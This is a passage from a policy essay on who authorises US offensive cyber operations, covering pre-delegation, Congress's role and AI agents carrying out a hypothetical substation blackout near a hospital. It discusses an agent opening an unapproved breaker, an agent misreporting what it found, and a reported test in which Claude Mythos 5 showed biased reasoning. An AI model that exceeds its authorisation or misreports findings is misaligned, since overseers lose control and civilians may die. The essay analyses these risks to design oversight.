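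The memorandum also doesn't make clear who would be the handler. It authorises companies to conduct operations, but its sentence on the directors' powers refers to operations by "personnel of their respective departments". If government staff must carry out the operations, the company is closer to a supplier of tools and targets. If the company's own staff may do so, they take a legal risk, because American law makes it a crime to break into computers, with an exception for authorised law enforcement activity. ComplexDiscovery points out that the exception neither mentions private parties acting under federal direction nor requires that government employees do the work, and that no court case has tested it. An agent that went beyond the written approval would presumably weaken the company's claim to the exception.

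#### The procedures due in October

The directors had 60 days to write the procedures, until 11 October 2026 according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage*. The procedures determine almost all the practical details. They must set standards for the companies, provide templates for proposals, and keep these operations from clashing with those of the military and the intelligence agencies. They must also let the government require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company loses if it breaks its contract.

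The directors do not appear to have published any procedures and may have missed the deadline. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still working to fill the programme's leadership posts and had not resolved how to pay or protect companies. Parts of the procedures may never become public because they must follow a classified annex.

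Companies may also stay away because the risks are unclear. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects that executives of the firms large enough to make a difference won't take on operations with poorly defined legal and practical risks. If so, the programme may attract mostly smaller firms, which the memorandum welcomes as "more agile".

### Whether commanders should decide more for themselves

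Carvelli argues for delegation by comparing a bomb with a cyberattack. Suppose a commander can achieve the same result by destroying a building or by infecting a router inside it. The commander can approve the bomb alone but must ask Washington about the router, and so will tend to choose the bomb. The strict rule on cyberattacks was meant to reduce risk, but in this case it leads to more destruction. Carvelli quotes Lieutenant General Edward Cardon, a former head of Army Cyber Command, who similarly argued in 2017 that it should not be harder to use cyber weapons than kinetic ones.

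Carvelli proposed limiting commanders to a menu of reversible attacks that national leaders had approved beforehand. Commanders could flood a website with traffic, encrypt an adversary's programs, scramble a system's software in a way that only the attacker could undo, or fake damage. One of Carvelli's examples is encrypting the systems of North Korea's two oil refineries, which would interrupt fuel for both military vehicles and farming.

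That example shows the problem with using reversibility as a test. Decrypting the refineries' computers would restart the fuel supply, but it would not undo a missed harvest or the hunger that followed. Carvelli also suggests disrupting an electrical system as a cheap alternative to destroying it, so the substation attack might well qualify for the menu despite the risk to the hospital's patients.

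Some object that nobody can predict the side effects of a cyberattack. Carvelli replies that estimates are improving and that reversible effects limit the harm. Another objection is that a commander's staff lacks the skill to design such attacks. Carvelli replies that most countries use commercial software that attackers already know, and that Cyber Command had 27 combat mission teams and 25 support teams to help. AI agents have probably strengthened the reply about skill, since they can do much of the technical work. They help less with predicting side effects, because a commander with a more capable agent may still not know what a foreign hospital depends on.

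Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who co-chaired a congressional commission on cyber policy, defended NSPM-13 on similar grounds when the Biden administration reviewed it. In a statement published by the political news site WisPolitics, he argued that quick, time-sensitive operations were an essential deterrent against countries such as Russia. SC Media's *Reduced DOD cyber oversight criticized* reports a more specific objection, to "additional oversight and interagency input in the midst of the execution phase".

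Supporters of delegation also appeal to experience before 2018. According to *National Security Decision Making in the Age of Technology* (2021), a law journal article, the government changed course largely because it had concluded that restraint and slow responses had encouraged adversaries. The article doesn't present faster approval as a cure, and it cites the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, as one sign that the country's cyber security was still inadequate. Gallagher and Senator Angus King were more positive in their letter in WisPolitics' *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*, crediting the new policies with helping to limit Russian information operations against American elections. Even if that's right, the results of disrupting propagandists' computers are poor evidence of what would happen after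 an attack that cut off a power supply.

Critics reply that other things matter besides speed. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop (*State to gain authorities to monitor DOD cyber ops*) that the Pentagon's emphasis on speed did not take enough account of other concerns. These included the diplomatic risk that a country would believe the United States had violated its sovereignty while attacking somebody else, and the example that American conduct sets for other states. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security site, argues that no single agency, military or intelligence, can balance such interests alone.

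The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Gallagher objected most sharply to officials intervening during an operation, but critics of delegation can get most of what they want from a review before it starts. For the substation, the State Department could comment while planners are still choosing breakers, and the secretary could then approve the attack without more meetings. The case for delegation is strongest when a target may disappear within hours and the worst result is a broken website. It is weak for an attack on a power grid, because there is usually time to consult other agencies and the military may know little about the civilians who get power from the same line.

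An AI agent also extends delegation beyond people. A president who delegates to a secretary, and a secretary who delegates to a commander, are each trusting a person they can question and dismiss. If the commander then gives an AI agent a broad goal, the agent makes the last few choices, some of which may kill people.

### The substation request and the hospital

The handler in the substation case almost certainly can't approve the blackout alone. The request goes to Cyber Command's commander, who may be able to approve it if the secretary has passed down the necessary authority. If not, it goes to the secretary, who can approve it if the president has delegated the mission and the lawyers think the attack falls below a use of force. Otherwise it goes to the president.

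Under the 2012 test, the attack might have needed the president's approval whatever the hospital's situation, because blacking out a military base could easily provoke a significant response. If the planners expected the adversary to blame a faulty relay and do nothing, the need for approval would depend mainly on the hospital.

Suppose analysts estimate a 30 percent chance that the hospital is on the same line. If it is, they estimate a 10 percent chance that its generator fails and, if it fails, a 50 percent chance that somebody dies. The chance of a death is 1.5 percent (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5). Few people would call that "reasonably likely", so the secretary could make the decision. An engineer then confirms that the hospital is on the line and that its generator is away for repair. The chance of a death is now 50 percent, so the decision moves to the president, even though the target and the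 commands are the same.

This gives a department that wants to keep the decision a reason not to call the engineer. PPD-20 dealt with this by requiring reasonable efforts to find out who might be affected, and any rule based on a forecast needs a similar requirement.

The forecast also depends on what counts as one operation, which matters in practice when an agent can attack many sites at once. If the military attacks 50 substations, each with a 1.5 percent chance of causing a death, the chance of at least one death is about 53 percent (1 − 0.985^50), assuming the risks are independent. A single request for all 50 attacks should go to the president, but if the military requests each attack separately, the requests might never reach the president.

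The same arithmetic would apply to the 2026 programme if the line fed the fraud gang's building instead of a base. The directors could approve the attack at 1.5 percent, provided it did not amount to a use of force, but would probably have to refuse it at 50 percent. The published text does not specify whom they should ask in that case.

All this assumes that somebody knows which breakers will open. Suppose the secretary approves opening breakers 4 and 7 after an engineer has checked that neither supplies the hospital. The agent can't get into the controller for breaker 7, but it finds that opening breaker 12, further up the line, would also cut off the base. Breaker 12 supplies the whole district. If the agent has permission to find its own way to black out the base, it can open breaker 12, and the agent, rather than anybody with authority, has in effect forecast the consequences.

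One remedy is to approve only the breakers that somebody has checked and to enforce that limit with ordinary code. Another is to base the forecast on the worst option the agent is allowed to choose. If the agent is allowed to choose breaker 12, planners have to assume that the district and the hospital will lose power, and send the request to someone who can approve that outcome. Planners who want to keep the decision at a lower level then have a good reason to narrow the agent's choices.

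The agent could also stop and send a new request. This keeps the decision with the right person, but much of the new forecast would come from the agent, since only it has seen the control system. An agent with the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in Claude Mythos 5 might report that breaker 12 carries no sensitive loads when it has failed to find any. The secretary or the president should therefore see the controller's own files, and the opinion of an engineer who has read them, before deciding about the hospital.

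## Approval given in advance when there is no time to ask

Pre-delegation is much older than cyber operations. Before radio, naval captains sailed with written orders for situations in which they could not ask their superiors. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 book chapter by Feaver and Geers, compares how the United States pre-delegated authority over nuclear weapons with how it might do so for cyber operations.

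The approver won't see the facts of the day, so the order has to settle six things beforehand:

- who may act, and whether they may pass the authority on
- the trigger, meaning what must have happened first
- which targets they may attack
- the maximum effect they may cause
- when the authority ends
- whom they must tell, and how soon

If the order omits one of these, the delegate decides it. An order that sets no maximum effect lets the delegate choose between a two-minute blackout and a two-week one. An order with no end date may still be in force long after the crisis that prompted it. NSPM-13 seems to be a milder kind of delegation, since the secretary still decides on each operation with current information.

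### Eisenhower's 1957 authorisation

On 22 May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances without asking first, if "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a stand-in. He wrote parts of the instructions himself, and later told the Pentagon to brief commanders on the instructions so that they would all understand them the same way.

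The main fear was a surprise Soviet attack that killed the president or cut communications before anyone could give an order. General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, had argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if Washington was destroyed. According to Feaver and Geers, political leaders wanted nuclear weapons to be always available, never used without permission, and under much tighter civilian control than other weapons. Measures that helped with one aim often made another harder to achieve.

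The alternatives to pre-delegation had serious problems. The presidency could pass to the vice president, the Speaker of the House and so on, but an attack might kill many of them, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. Passing command automatically to the next military officer was legally doubtful, and could leave several people each believing they were in charge when communications returned. Communications that could survive any attack would have been extremely expensive, if engineers could build them at all. Pre-delegation cost almost nothing, and the president could take back control if contact was restored.

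Up to seven senior commanders held this kind of authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. The government reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of it in 1976, but whether any remains is secret.

Under this arrangement, a commander who might have to act with no link to Washington needed everything required for a valid launch order, so a lock that only the president could open would have defeated the purpose. This unavoidably left the crews below unable to tell an unauthorised order from a real one, and the safeguard was the commander's integrity.

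In 1957 LeMay told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. He would probably have had time to phone for approval while the aircraft gathered, so his statement shows how a commander might act on advance approval even when there is time to ask.

Advance approval could also cover too many targets. In some circumstances, a plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changes that would allow a response against only one of the two countries and would require a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack. Until then, the plan apparently allowed a nuclear attack on China in response to a Soviet attack.

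Feaver and Geers find the case for nuclear pre-delegation much stronger for air defence than for attack. Air defence missiles were useful only for a short time. They would also have exploded mostly over the United States and Canada, so a mistake was less likely to widen the war than a mistaken strike on Soviet territory. Even so, Eisenhower accepted pre-delegation reluctantly and was personally involved in the question of weapons that might explode over allies.

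### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Feaver and Geers see three similarities between nuclear and cyber attacks: both can arrive very fast, both can come by surprise, and both involve technical details that few political leaders understand. Leaders may therefore do better to set out what they want calmly beforehand than to learn about networks during an attack.

They also see two differences between nuclear and cyber attacks that weaken the case for pre-delegation in cyber operations. One is attribution, or identifying who is responsible. A ballistic missile's path shows where it came from, but most cyber investigations end at a hacked computer that the attacker has abandoned. The other is impact. Presidents accepted the risks of nuclear pre-delegation because without it the country might have been unable to respond to its own destruction, but after a cyberattack the president will probably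 be alive and reachable.

Feaver and Geers conclude that commanders should get advance authority mainly for defence, which often works even when the attacker is unknown. In 2008, for example, the Pentagon found malicious code on classified and unclassified military systems. It suspected a foreign intelligence agency but could not be certain which one. It responded anyway by banning USB flash drives throughout its operations, because an infected drive had introduced the code.

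Feaver and Geers would allow commanders to escalate in steps against an attack still under way, first discarding the hostile traffic, then stopping the harmful program on the attacking computer, then shutting that computer down, and in extreme cases bombing it. But significant retaliation would require positive identification of the attacker, and a counterstrike could damage an adversary's computers or data only if nothing else would stop a grievous attack. They warn that the attacking computer might also serve a hospital, and that disrupting it could lead to war crimes charges.

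Some of this 2017 reasoning is out of date because AI agents have weakened two of its arguments. The first was that an aggressive counterattack would need so much human planning that pre-delegation might be unnecessary. The second was that defenders would have time to notice an attack because intruders moved at human speed.

The arguments about attribution and impact are stronger, because they don't depend on how fast an attacker works. Retaliation is also rarely urgent. Iran may have waited two years to retaliate for Stuxnet, and after North Korea hacked Sony Pictures, President Obama promised a response at a time of America's choosing. Still, Feaver and Geers expected advance authority for cyber operations to spread beyond defence, as it had for nuclear weapons.

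### Emergency actions under PPD-20

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-20*, the leaked 2012 directive, let the Secretary of Defense take an "Emergency Cyber Action" when there was no time to get the president's approval. Other department heads with suitable powers could do the same under procedures the president had approved. The action had to be defensive, against an imminent threat or an attack already under way, though the threat could come from outside cyberspace. The official also had to determine that the action met seven conditions:

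1. It was necessary in self-defence, to prevent imminent loss of life or significant damage with lasting national impact. The damage had to be to the government's essential functions, critical infrastructure and key resources, or a military mission.
2. Ordinary network defence or law enforcement would be insufficient or too slow, and no other previously approved activity would be more appropriate.
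3. It was reasonably likely not to have "significant consequences", such as a death.
4. The official would conduct it in a way intended to be nonlethal in purpose, action and consequence.
5. It would be no larger, wider or longer than necessary to deal with the threat.
6. The official had coordinated it with other departments where practicable.
7. It was consistent with the Constitution, other laws and presidential policy.

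The official then had to report to the president, through the national security adviser, as soon as feasible.

Under the third condition, operations above that threshold still needed the president's approval, however urgent they were. The emergency power was most clearly useful for operations with effects inside the United States, which normally needed the president's approval even when the expected harm was small. Emergency operations of this kind had to meet extra conditions, including that civilian agencies, even with military support, could not prevent the harm in time.

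The directive clearly states four of the six parts: who may act, the trigger, the maximum effect and the duty to report. It names no targets, which is understandable when nobody knows where an attack will come from, and it sets no end date for the authority. It is not publicly known whether a similar emergency power exists under NSPM-13.

### MonsterMind

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former National Security Agency contractor who had leaked PPD-20, told Wired magazine that the agency was working on a program called MonsterMind, according to NWAOnline's *Report details NSA plans for cyberwarfare tool* (2014). He said it would constantly search internet traffic for patterns that suggested a foreign cyberattack, and could then retaliate without human involvement.

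The evidence that MonsterMind would counterattack by itself is thin and comes mainly from Snowden's account. SecurityWeek reported that a leaked document showed a tool that could detect attacks and respond automatically, and that Wired had reviewed some of the leaked documents. But "respond" could mean blocking traffic, which is ordinary defence. The NSA declined to discuss specifics, and there is no public evidence that it finished or used the system.

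Snowden objected mainly that attackers route their attacks through other countries. Somebody in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then hit a Russian hospital. Snowden also said the system would need secret access to virtually all private communications coming into the United States.

A counterattack of this kind would have been hard to fit within PPD-20's emergency procedure. The White House required a senior official to determine that the particular action was necessary and unlikely to have significant consequences, which nobody can do before the initial attack has happened.

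### When the delegate is an AI agent

An officer who has to decide whether an attack has begun can phone the power company, check the news or ask a colleague whether the data looks odd. An AI agent might read the data faster and more accurately, but it depends more heavily on that data, which an adversary can tamper with.

The nearest nuclear precedent is the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, which Feaver and Geers say provided for a nuclear response if it detected physical signs of a nuclear strike. But log files, unlike the blast and radiation from a nuclear explosion, are easy to forge. A third country that wanted two others to fight could plant false logs for the agent to find, or a fake order from the agent's handler.

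The agent might also mislead itself, as Claude Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's tests, and conclude too readily that the trigger has occurred. Copies of the same agent would probably make the same mistake at the same time, whereas seven Cold War commanders would have been less likely to misread a warning in the same way.

No one can hold the agent responsible either. A commander who exceeds an authorisation can face a court martial, and knows this beforehand. If an agent exceeds one, responsibility has to rest with the people who approved the wording, built the agent or switched it on. Each of them could plausibly blame another, so the authorisation should name the person who answers for the agent's judgement of whether the trigger has been met.

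The Pentagon's leadership seems willing to accept some risk that AI systems won't reliably do what their owners intend, a problem called imperfect alignment. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a January 2026 strategy memo in which the Secretary of Defense wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

In one safer design, a commander, not the agent, decides that the attack has happened and sends a coded message. Ordinary software holds the breaker commands until it has verified that message. This suits a planned attack, but it is too slow if the response has to come within seconds.

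### A sample authorisation for the substation

In one version of the substation case, the president approved the blackout a week ago, on condition that the adversary attacked first. Suppose the base houses the unit that would attack the home country's power grid. Leaving aside whether the president needs the legislature's consent, the authorisation might read like this:

| Part | Sample wording |
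|---|---|
| Who may act | The agent already in the adversary's network, after the commander has armed it. It may not pass this authority to another agent. |
| Trigger | Breakers open without permission at three or more home substations within ten minutes, and the agent traces the commands to the adversary. |
| Targets | Breakers 4 and 7 at the named substation, once an engineer has confirmed that neither supplies the hospital. |
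| Maximum effect | Two hours without power at the base. The agent then closes the breakers and does not repeat the attack. |
| Until when | 72 hours after arming, or earlier if the handler sends a stop command. |
| Duty to report | The agent sends its evidence to the handler at once. The commander tells the secretary and the president within an hour. |

This is tighter than many real orders probably are, but it still has serious faults.

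A faulty software update opens breakers at three substations in the home country. The agent searches the grid company's network, finds traces of the adversary's spies, who have been there for months, and wrongly blames them for opening the breakers.

The share of strikes that would be mistaken depends on how rare real attacks are. Suppose accidents of this size happen four times a year and the agent wrongly blames the adversary for 5 percent of them. That gives 0.2 mistaken strikes a year (4 × 0.05). If a real attack comes once in 20 years and the agent recognises it 95 percent of the time, there are about 0.05 justified strikes a year (0.05 × 0.95). Over the long run, about four in five strikes would be responses to accidents.

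The 72-hour limit helps a lot if the commander arms the agent only in a crisis. If the chance of a real attack during those three days is 10 percent, the chance of a justified strike is 9.5 percent and the chance of a mistaken one is about 0.16 percent (0.2 × 3/365). But if officials renew the authority every three days out of habit, most strikes will again be mistakes. Calling the grid company would also help, and there is time to do so if the blackout is meant as retaliation.

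**A wrongly identified attacker.** A third country breaks into the adversary's computers and uses them to attack the home grid. The agent correctly traces the commands to those computers and cuts the power to the base. It has followed the authorisation exactly, but the country it hit had not attacked the grid and may now retaliate.

Better tracing might not solve this within ten minutes, since such investigations can take months or never reach an answer. The sample wording also combines two purposes, stopping the attack and punishing the attacker. Only punishment requires knowing who is behind the attack, and it can wait, even though stopping the attack may be urgent. The blackout is a poor way to stop the attack, because the base may have generators and the commands may come from somewhere else.

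In hour 30 the agent loses contact with its handler. The adversary may have cut the link as it began its attack, or an administrator may have unplugged a cable. The sample wording covers neither event. A ceasefire could begin in hour 31 without the agent learning of it. If the link fails after the breakers open, the agent may be unable to close them again, and they could stay open past the two-hour limit.

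Nuclear planners used pre-delegation because silence might mean that the government no longer existed. Britain prepared for the same possibility by placing a handwritten letter from the prime minister in a safe on each missile submarine. The letter told the commander what to do in a nuclear war. Missing a chance to black out a base is far less serious than failing to answer a nuclear attack, so the agent should lose its authority when it loses contact. The authorisation should also state that lost contact is never evidence of an attack.

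The amended authorisation would let the agent do much less alone. While an attack was under way, the agent could stop a harmful program on a listed computer, provided it was still in contact. For the blackout, a commander would have to confirm the attack and the attacker's identity, and by then there would usually be time to send an ordinary request up the chain of command.

### Human control of nuclear launch

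Governments have taken a firmer position on nuclear weapons. President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people must keep control over the decision to use them, though the agreement was a political statement, not a treaty. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked this principle to a provision then before Congress.

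The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, makes it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section contains no explicit ban or penalty. It also doesn't clearly rule out an arrangement like Eisenhower's, because a general acting on advance authority is still a human taking positive action.

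Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a stricter proposal, a draft defence bill from June 2026 that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to do. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated version of the defence bill on 8 December, but it had not yet become law. The June ban will take effect only if the final law includes it.

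Even under a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, an AI system could still supply the false warning on which a president acts. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries need cooperative agreements to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into working safeguards.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. In general, an adversary may doubt that a leader would order a launch, but has less reason to doubt a machine that will launch automatically. Automatic launch also makes a false alarm much more dangerous, because nobody can call off the launch at the last moment.

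Rules are also easier to write for a nuclear launch than for a cyberattack, because a launch is a distinct act that everyone recognises. A cyber operation can involve hundreds of small steps, most of them harmless. The June draft's nuclear ban covers only the decision to launch or detonate, so it would not stop an AI agent from deciding by itself to cut the power to an adversary's missile base.

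## What Congress decides and when it is told

The request to black out the substation can reach the president without anyone in Congress hearing about it. Congress has the most influence years beforehand, when it writes laws and budgets. It can also respond afterwards, once the Pentagon reports what it did. Congress has four tools.

| Tool | When it takes effect | In the substation case |
|---|---|---|
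| Declaring or authorising war | Before or during a conflict | Congress approves a war, and the blackout is one small part of it |
| Standing statutes | Often years beforehand | A law forbids an agent to open breakers that nobody has approved |
| Notice | Usually after the attack | Some members learn of the blackout and can ask about the hospital |
| Money | Mostly in yearly budgets | Congress refuses to pay for such agents, or bans one use of them |

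Congress can consent only by voting for war or passing a statute. Members who are notified of an attack can't veto it, and Congress may fund an AI agent without approving any particular use of it.

### The War Powers Resolution

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. According to Waxman, its drafters wanted a proper debate before the country went to war and did not want one person to be able to start a violent conflict except in an extreme emergency. Presidents have since claimed and used a much wider power to act alone.

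Congress tried to take some of that power back with the War Powers Resolution, passed in 1973 over President Nixon's veto. Unless Congress has declared war, the president must report to it within 48 hours of sending armed forces into hostilities or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. The president must then end the operation within 60 days of the date the report is due, unless Congress authorises it or extends the deadline. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely. The president is also supposed to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", which leaves the president a lot of discretion.

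These deadlines suit a troop deployment or a bombing campaign. A two-hour power outage at the base would end about two months before the 60-day limit expires, so the limit could not stop it.

The resolution may not apply to a cyberattack, because it doesn't define "hostilities". In 2011, after American forces had been operating over Libya for more than 60 days, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not count as hostilities because the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the violence used were all limited. Most cyberattacks would pass those tests more easily than an air campaign did. In the substation case, there is no exchange of fire, and the handler is probably in an office in the United States.

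However, cutting the power to a military base could reasonably count as hostilities under the War Powers Resolution, because it disables part of an adversary's armed forces, as a bomb might, and the adversary may shoot back. The resolution also covers imminent hostilities, so a blackout likely to provoke an armed response within days could require a report to Congress within 48 hours, even if the blackout itself did not count as hostilities.

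The executive could also argue that the War Powers Resolution doesn't cover an AI agent, since it applies to sending in "United States Armed Forces" and a program is not a member of them. But if only the location of soldiers mattered, no cyberattack launched from home could count as hostilities. Congress seems to have assumed in 2018 that some could, because it affirmed the Pentagon's authority for cyber operations "short of hostilities", a phrase that would add little if every cyber operation fell short of them.

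### What the president claims, and Waxman's alternative

The executive branch thinks the president can order most cyberattacks without asking Congress. Waxman quotes a 2020 speech in which the Defense Department's general counsel said the department analyses cyber operations like any other military operation. On this view, the president may use armed force to serve important national interests, provided the operation's expected nature, scope and duration don't amount to "war" in the constitutional sense. The president may also use force to defend the nation, and the general counsel concluded that the president can order cyber operations for that purpose "even if they amount to use of force".

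Government lawyers usually consider the danger to American troops and the risk of reprisals when they decide whether something is a war. In a 2018 opinion on air strikes against Syria, the Justice Department treated steps that made retaliation less likely as support for the president's authority. By this reasoning the substation attack would almost certainly not be a war, since it is short and puts no American soldier in immediate danger. Hiding who did it might even strengthen the president's case, because an adversary that doesn't know whom to blame is less likely to retaliate.

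Waxman and Jack Goldsmith, another legal scholar, have objected to this way of thinking about what they call light-footprint warfare, which includes drone strikes as well as cyber operations. A president can use such tools often because few Americans die in these operations and they attract little attention. For the same reasons, public debate is a poor check on mistakes and excesses. An AI agent probably makes this worse. If one handler can do the work of a large team, fewer people inside the government know about the operation and can object to it.

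Despite that objection, Waxman doesn't think Congress should have to vote on each attack. Waxman argues that cyberattacks alone are rarely exercises of war powers and may never be. War powers became a special category because war costs American lives and can escalate, and most cyberattacks carry little risk of either. Waxman would classify them under several other powers, depending on the facts:

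- **Military activity short of combat.** In 1941 Attorney General Robert Jackson concluded that the president could have American soldiers train British pilots, which weakened Germany without an American attack on it. Waxman compares this to breaking into foreign networks to stop hackers, and perhaps to the reported American operation in 2019 that wiped systems Iran used to target ships.
- **Foreign relations.** Briefly switching off an enemy's systems can be a threat, much like flying aircraft over its territory.
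- **Intelligence.** Stuxnet comes closer to war than most cyberattacks, but Waxman thinks it looks even more like the sabotage that intelligence agencies have long carried out.
- **Foreign commerce.** Attackers interfere with data flowing between countries, often on privately owned equipment. The Constitution explicitly gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce.

Waxman thinks this classification gives Congress a stronger basis for regulation, although it might seem to favour the president. Congress already restricts how the military trains foreign forces, and has at times restricted where troops may be stationed in peacetime. It could limit military cyber operations in the same way, but has mostly chosen not to.

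Waxman's other reason is practical. The government starts a conventional attack at a particular moment, so Congress can vote on whether to start it. Cyber Command's campaigns run all the time against several adversaries at once, and a vote on every step would make them impossible.

That is convincing for an operation that deletes files from a propagandist's server, but less so for the substation, where the operation changes from spying to cutting power at a clear moment. Waxman allows for rare attacks that look like discrete uses of military force, though cutting power to a single base and a hospital is probably too small to qualify.

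But Congress doesn't need to win the argument about war powers to regulate the agent. It could pass a law requiring a person to approve every command that an AI agent sends to civilian power equipment. A president might object that the law interfered with the commander in chief's powers. Jackson, by then a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1952 that a president's power is at its lowest when the president acts against the will of Congress, so a president who defied the law would at least be in a weaker position than if Congress had passed no law.

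### The 2026 war with Iran

President Trump began the war with Iran without authorisation from Congress, and members who wanted to stop it found that hard to do once it had started. In early June the House voted 215 to 208 to direct the president to end the war, with four Republicans joining the Democrats (The Week, *Will US Congress's rebuke of Trump affect the Iran war at all?*, 2026). It was the House's fourth attempt that year and the first to succeed. The Senate agreed on 23 June by 50 votes to 48 (DeCamp, *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*, 2026). It was the first time both chambers had approved such a direction to a president under the 1973 War Powers Resolution, according to Zengerle (*US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026).

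The Iran resolution did not bind the president because Congress passed it as a concurrent resolution, which doesn't need a president's signature. The War Powers Resolution lets Congress use one, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress can't change people's legal rights and duties without sending the measure to the president. Outside the Beltway's *Congress Invokes War Powers Resolution on Iran War* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Iran resolution lacked the force of law. A joint resolution would have been binding, but the president can veto one, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end American support for the Saudi war in Yemen. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, far more than opponents of the Iran war had.

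Finucane and Bridgeman argued in July that Trump had defied Congress, and they called for firmer action (*How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, 2026). Such action lacked a majority in the Senate, which rejected another war powers measure in September (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*). December's compromise defence bill doesn't limit the war either (The Defense Post, *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits*, 2026), but it does add oversight (Myers, *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*, 2026).

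Opponents of the Iran war had months to organise, and the war was public knowledge. A vote has almost no chance of stopping a secret attack that takes one afternoon. If Congress wants a say in the substation case, it has to act before the agent starts the operation.

### What Congress has already authorised

Congress has acted beforehand, mostly to make cyber operations easier. Section 394 of title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces, dates from 2015, and Congress expanded it in 2018. It affirms that the Pentagon's authority includes cyber operations short of hostilities or in places without hostilities. The listed purposes include deterrence, protecting American forces and "preparation of the environment", which means groundwork for a possible later operation. The agent's six hours inside the power network would fit that last purpose well.

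Section 394 does not authorise any specific attack or change the War Powers Resolution. It requires the secretary of defense to brief the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers every quarter on the previous quarter's cyber operations.

Other laws give broader authority against particular opponents. A 2022 law applies when the president determines that a foreign power is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the government or critical infrastructure. The president may then authorise the secretary, acting through Cyber Command, to operate in foreign networks to deter the attacks or defend against them. A 2023 law lets the secretary conduct cyber operations against Mexican criminal organisations that smuggle drugs, weapons or people across the border.

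The 2022 law is in effect an advance approval from Congress. It specifies who may act and what must happen first, and it limits operations to a defensive purpose. But it sets no limit on their effects and no end date, so the executive branch decides whether causing a blackout is an acceptable response to a foreign hacking campaign.

### Notice within 48 hours

Section 395 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the secretary to notify the defence committees in writing of any "sensitive military cyber operation" no later than 48 hours after it. An operation is sensitive if it meets all of these conditions:

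- The US armed forces carry it out.
- They intend it to have a cyber effect on a foreign terrorist organisation or a country, including the country's armed forces and proxies.
- The United States is not in hostilities with that target, or has not publicly acknowledged that it is.
- The operation meets at least one of five risk tests, or the secretary decides that it should count.

An operation meets one of the first four risk tests if it has a medium or high estimate of collateral effects, intelligence gain or loss, probability of political retaliation, or probability of unwanted detection. It meets the fifth if it actually results in medium or high collateral effects. The law does not define "medium" or "high", so the Pentagon has some freedom to decide what it must report.

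The substation attack would probably qualify as sensitive because of the risks of retaliation and lost intelligence, even if planners considered the risk to the hospital low. If the hospital loses power and patients die, the operation becomes sensitive under the fifth test regardless of the forecast, provided someone in the Pentagon learns what happened.

The largest exclusion covers acknowledged hostilities. If the United States blacked out an Iranian base during open fighting in 2026, section 395 would not require notice, even if the blackout also hit a hospital. But section 395 takes the meaning of "hostilities" from the War Powers Resolution, so an administration that denied being in hostilities to avoid the Resolution's 60-day limit would have trouble claiming that hostilities excused it from notifying the committees.

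The law exempts covert action, which has its own rules, and exercises held with the consent of every country where their intended effects will occur. It also doesn't cover private companies that attack foreign criminals under the August 2026 memorandum, because the companies aren't part of the armed forces and an ordinary criminal gang isn't a country or a foreign terrorist organisation.

Section 396 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary to send the committees the combined results of legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended as weapons every quarter. The secretary must also notify the committees within 48 hours if the military uses as a weapon a capability that has passed such a review. Section 396 has no exclusion for open hostilities, so it would cover some wartime attacks that section 395 does not.

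Section 396 is hard to apply to an AI agent. Reviewers can read a fixed program such as Industroyer to see what it will do, but an agent that writes its commands as it goes may do something that nobody reviewed. It might also open the breakers with the power company's own control software, as the attackers in Ukraine did in 2015. Lawyers would then have to decide whether the "capability" was the agent, the commands or the company's software. The sensible answer is the agent together with everything it may do, but the section doesn't settle the question.

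The secretary must tell the committees at least 14 days before changing the procedures for notifying them under either section, which is more warning than Congress required for attacks.

### Covert action

If the Central Intelligence Agency ran the agent instead of Cyber Command, the rules for covert action would apply. A covert action is an activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the American government's role hidden. The president must approve it in a document called a finding, which can't authorise something that has already happened. In an emergency, the president can decide first but must put the decision in writing within 48 hours.

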